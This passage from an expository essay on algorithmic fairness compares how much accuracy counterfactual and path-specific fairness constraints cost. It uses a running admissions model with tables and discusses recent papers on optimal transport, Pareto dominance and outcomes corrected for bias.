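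The same calculation applies to a single path. Changing A only along A → X changes the expected outcome by 2, so the excess loss of E + X − A is ¼ × 2² = 1. In this model, if the designer accepts department choice as resolving, the excess loss is 1 instead of 9.

The designer has to estimate what each person's features would have been had A been different. Zhou and colleagues prove that if these estimates are off by at most ε, and predictions change by at most L for each unit of change in the features, then switching A changes a person's prediction by at most Lε on average. But the data may not support accurate estimates. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) note that measures of counterfactual fairness often can't be determined from the available data and assumptions. They instead calculate a range of possible values,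 using COMPAS as an example.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that features and A reveal all of the noise. It assumes only that one hidden variable, such as a student's ability, can be recovered. The rest is luck, such as a noisy neighbour during homework, and is redrawn for the counterfactual version of the student. The best fair predictor ranks each student among those of the same group and ability, then averages the groups' predictions at that rank.

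They also derive the excess loss from a partial correction. If a designer tolerates a fraction u of the original unfairness, the excess loss is (1 − √u)² times that of a full correction. Unfairness is a squared distance here, so halving the influence of A leaves a quarter of the unfairness. In the running model, E + X − 1.5A halves the influence and has an error of 3.25. Its excess loss is 2.25, compared with 9 for the full correction, so removing the remaining half of the influence adds another 6.75.

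Estimating the best fair predictor from finite data adds further error. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the mean squared error of this estimate falls no faster than n^(−1/3), where n is the number of people in the sample, so halving it can take eight times as much data.

On the law school survey that Kusner and colleagues used, with race as the protected attribute, the new predictor's root mean squared error was 5.4% higher than the unconstrained predictor's (about 11% higher in mean squared error), and it left less than 1% of the original unfairness. A predictor that used only estimated ability had a root mean squared error 8.6% higher. With another way of estimating ability, the new method raised the error by only 0.2% but left 20% of the unfairness. The loss of accuracy from reducing unfairness in these data thus depends on how researchers estimate ability,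 which is unobserved.

Percentage increases in error can also exaggerate the loss of accuracy. In a simulation by Generali Lince and colleagues, the fair predictor's error was 101 times the unconstrained predictor's, because the outcome was almost perfectly predictable and the unconstrained error was close to zero. It is better to report the absolute increase as well.

A partial correction can also be spread across people in different ways. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026), which deals with demographic parity, compares two penalties on the gap between groups. One moves everyone's prediction part of the way toward parity. The other achieves parity for some people and leaves the rest of the gap alone, because closing it would require changes that are too large. An average error doesn't show this difference, though the people affected would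 notice it.

### When another policy is better for everyone

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) raise a more serious objection than lost accuracy. They consider a college with limited places, where the decision makers all want more graduates and a more diverse class but disagree about how much weight to give each. They prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning that there is another policy all of these decision makers would prefer.

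In their example of 100,000 hypothetical applicants, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and the test score. Its admissions policy must exclude the influence of race that passes from opportunities to the score without going through preparation. The only policy that meets this constraint is to admit everyone with the same probability.

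The argument starts with the applicant who has the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance across counterfactual versions of that applicant, whose race differs along the forbidden path. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it is at the maximum. If the counterfactual versions could have any test score, everyone in the other group must have the maximum chance. Applying the same argument to someone in that group shows that everyone in the applicant's own group must have it too. If the college also knows each applicant's age, and race doesn't affect age, it can base admission on age but must still ignore test scores.

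Nilforoshan and colleagues give an exception. If race changes everyone's score by the same amount, the college can use a separate cutoff for each group, with the cutoffs differing by that amount. The running model is of this kind. Suppose its noise is normally distributed and the university admits the half of its applicants with the highest scores:

| Predictor | Men among those admitted | Average outcome of those admitted |
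|---|---|---|
| E + X | 91% | 3.19 |
| 1.5E + X − A | 82% | 3.10 |
| E + X − A | 81% | 3.08 |
| 2E or 2.5E | 84% | 3.02 |
| E + X − 3A | 50% | 1.78 |
| E − ½X | 50% | 0.56 |
| A constant, with a lottery | 50% | 0 |

A university that uses 2E could switch to E + X − A and admit more women with better outcomes. A university that uses E − ½X could switch to E + X − 3A and more than triple the average outcome without admitting fewer women. But no policy dominates E + X − A. A single cutoff on E + X − A is equivalent to a separate cutoff on E + X for each sex, and Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that every efficient policy has this form.

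In this model, a university that can't see A ends up with a clearly worse policy, while one that can see A might not. The better policies use A openly. If that is illegal, the result counts against the legal restriction at least as much as against the constraint. The exception is also narrow. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect race to affect test scores in complex ways that vary between people, and the readers' preference for the way men write probably varies too.

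The lottery result assumes that fairness holds among applicants with identical features. Some versions of path-specific fairness require it only on average over broader groups. They avoid the lottery, but the policies that satisfy them are typically still dominated. The 2017 requirement is similarly loose because it compares the distribution of predictions over the whole population.

Some people would also accept a dominated policy. Nilforoshan and colleagues judge policies by their results and recommend building a preference for diversity directly into the objective. But someone who thinks it is wrong to mark a woman down for writing like a woman may tolerate fewer graduates to avoid doing so. The theorem does not cover this person's preferences.

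### When the outcomes are unjust

All of these losses are calculated as if the recorded outcome were correct. If the records contain the bias that the designer is trying to remove, that alone will make a fairer predictor look less accurate.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) develop this reply in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*. They describe a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome. Under their assumptions, the groups in that world have the same rate of good outcomes, so demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity can all hold at once. A constraint that lowers a predictor's accuracy in the real world can raise it in this one. They build on a study by Wick and colleagues, who simulated fair outcomes for their test data and found that fairness and accuracy increased together.

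The next table shows how much the choice of outcome matters in the running model. It compares the predictors on the recorded outcome, the outcome without unresolved influence (Y − A), and the outcome without any influence of A (Y − 3A).

| Predictor | Error on Y | Error on Y − A | Error on Y − 3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| E + X | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1.5E + X − A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| E + X − A | 2 | 1 | 5 |
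| 2.5E | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 2E | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| E + X − 3A | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| E − ½X | 14.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| A constant | 15 | 10 | 6 |

The most accurate predictor depends on the outcome. If the readers' preference is a bias that also distorts the outcome, E + X − A is the most accurate and has no excess loss. Dropping X and using 2E is then no less accurate than applying no constraint, and 2E is more accurate than 2.5E, which appeared more accurate on the recorded outcome.

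The table doesn't show which outcome is right. Subtracting A from Y assumes that department choice is resolving and the mark is not, and subtracting 3A assumes that nothing is resolving. A predictor built on the same assumptions as the corrected outcome is bound to score best on it, so agreement between fairness and accuracy on corrected outcomes is not independent evidence for the correction.

The same problem affects the tests by Leininger and colleagues. They adjusted simulated data and real US mortgage data with two methods, one of which was fairadapt. They then trained predictors under increasingly strict fairness constraints and found that the constraints no longer reduced accuracy. In the simulations, they could also compare the adjusted data with the true fair world. The mortgage data can't be checked this way because nobody knows what mortgage decisions would look like in a fair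 world. The mortgage result shows that the adjustment removed the difference between groups, leaving none for the constraint to remove, but it doesn't show that the adjusted outcomes match those of a fair world.

Withholding A, however, adds the same error for all three outcomes. In each column, the error of 2E is 1 higher than that of E + X − A, and the error of 2.5E is 1 higher than that of 1.5E + X − A. The gap between E − ½X and E + X − 3A is always 4.5. Correcting the outcome changes only the part that depends on A, while a designer without A loses innocent variation, which is the same in every version. People who disagree about which outcomes are fair can therefore still agree on how much error withholding A adds, provided the bias in the outcomes has this simple form.

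### Which cost to report

Error on recorded outcomes is the right measure when those outcomes determine what the decision maker gains or loses. If a borrower defaults because of earlier discrimination, the default is unjust, but the lender still loses the money. This measure also matters in legal disputes about business necessity. According to Plečko and Bareinboim, a large enough loss of accuracy helped to justify a practice in some European Court of Justice rulings.

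The error on corrected outcomes is better when the records measure what happened poorly, as they may for reoffending in COMPAS. The analyst should also report the error on the recorded outcomes and state the assumptions behind the correction. Both errors are informative if a university's outcome is a grade given by the same readers who marked the personal statements.

Mean squared error makes sense when the predictions are used as amounts, such as prices or salaries. It can mislead when an organization uses the predictions to select people. In the running model, an organization would admit the same applicants using 2E or 2.5E, although their errors differ by half a unit. E + X − 3A has an error of 10 but ranks people within each sex perfectly. For selection, it is better to report who gets in and how well they do.

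Path-specific excess loss is useful when people disagree about particular paths and want to know how much closing each one would increase the loss. The counterfactual-fairness formula gives the minimum increase from banning all of A's influence, as long as the predictor can use A. If the law forbids using A, the comparison has to be between predictors that don't use it. The difference in loss between 2E and E + X − A is then due to the law, not the fairness constraint.
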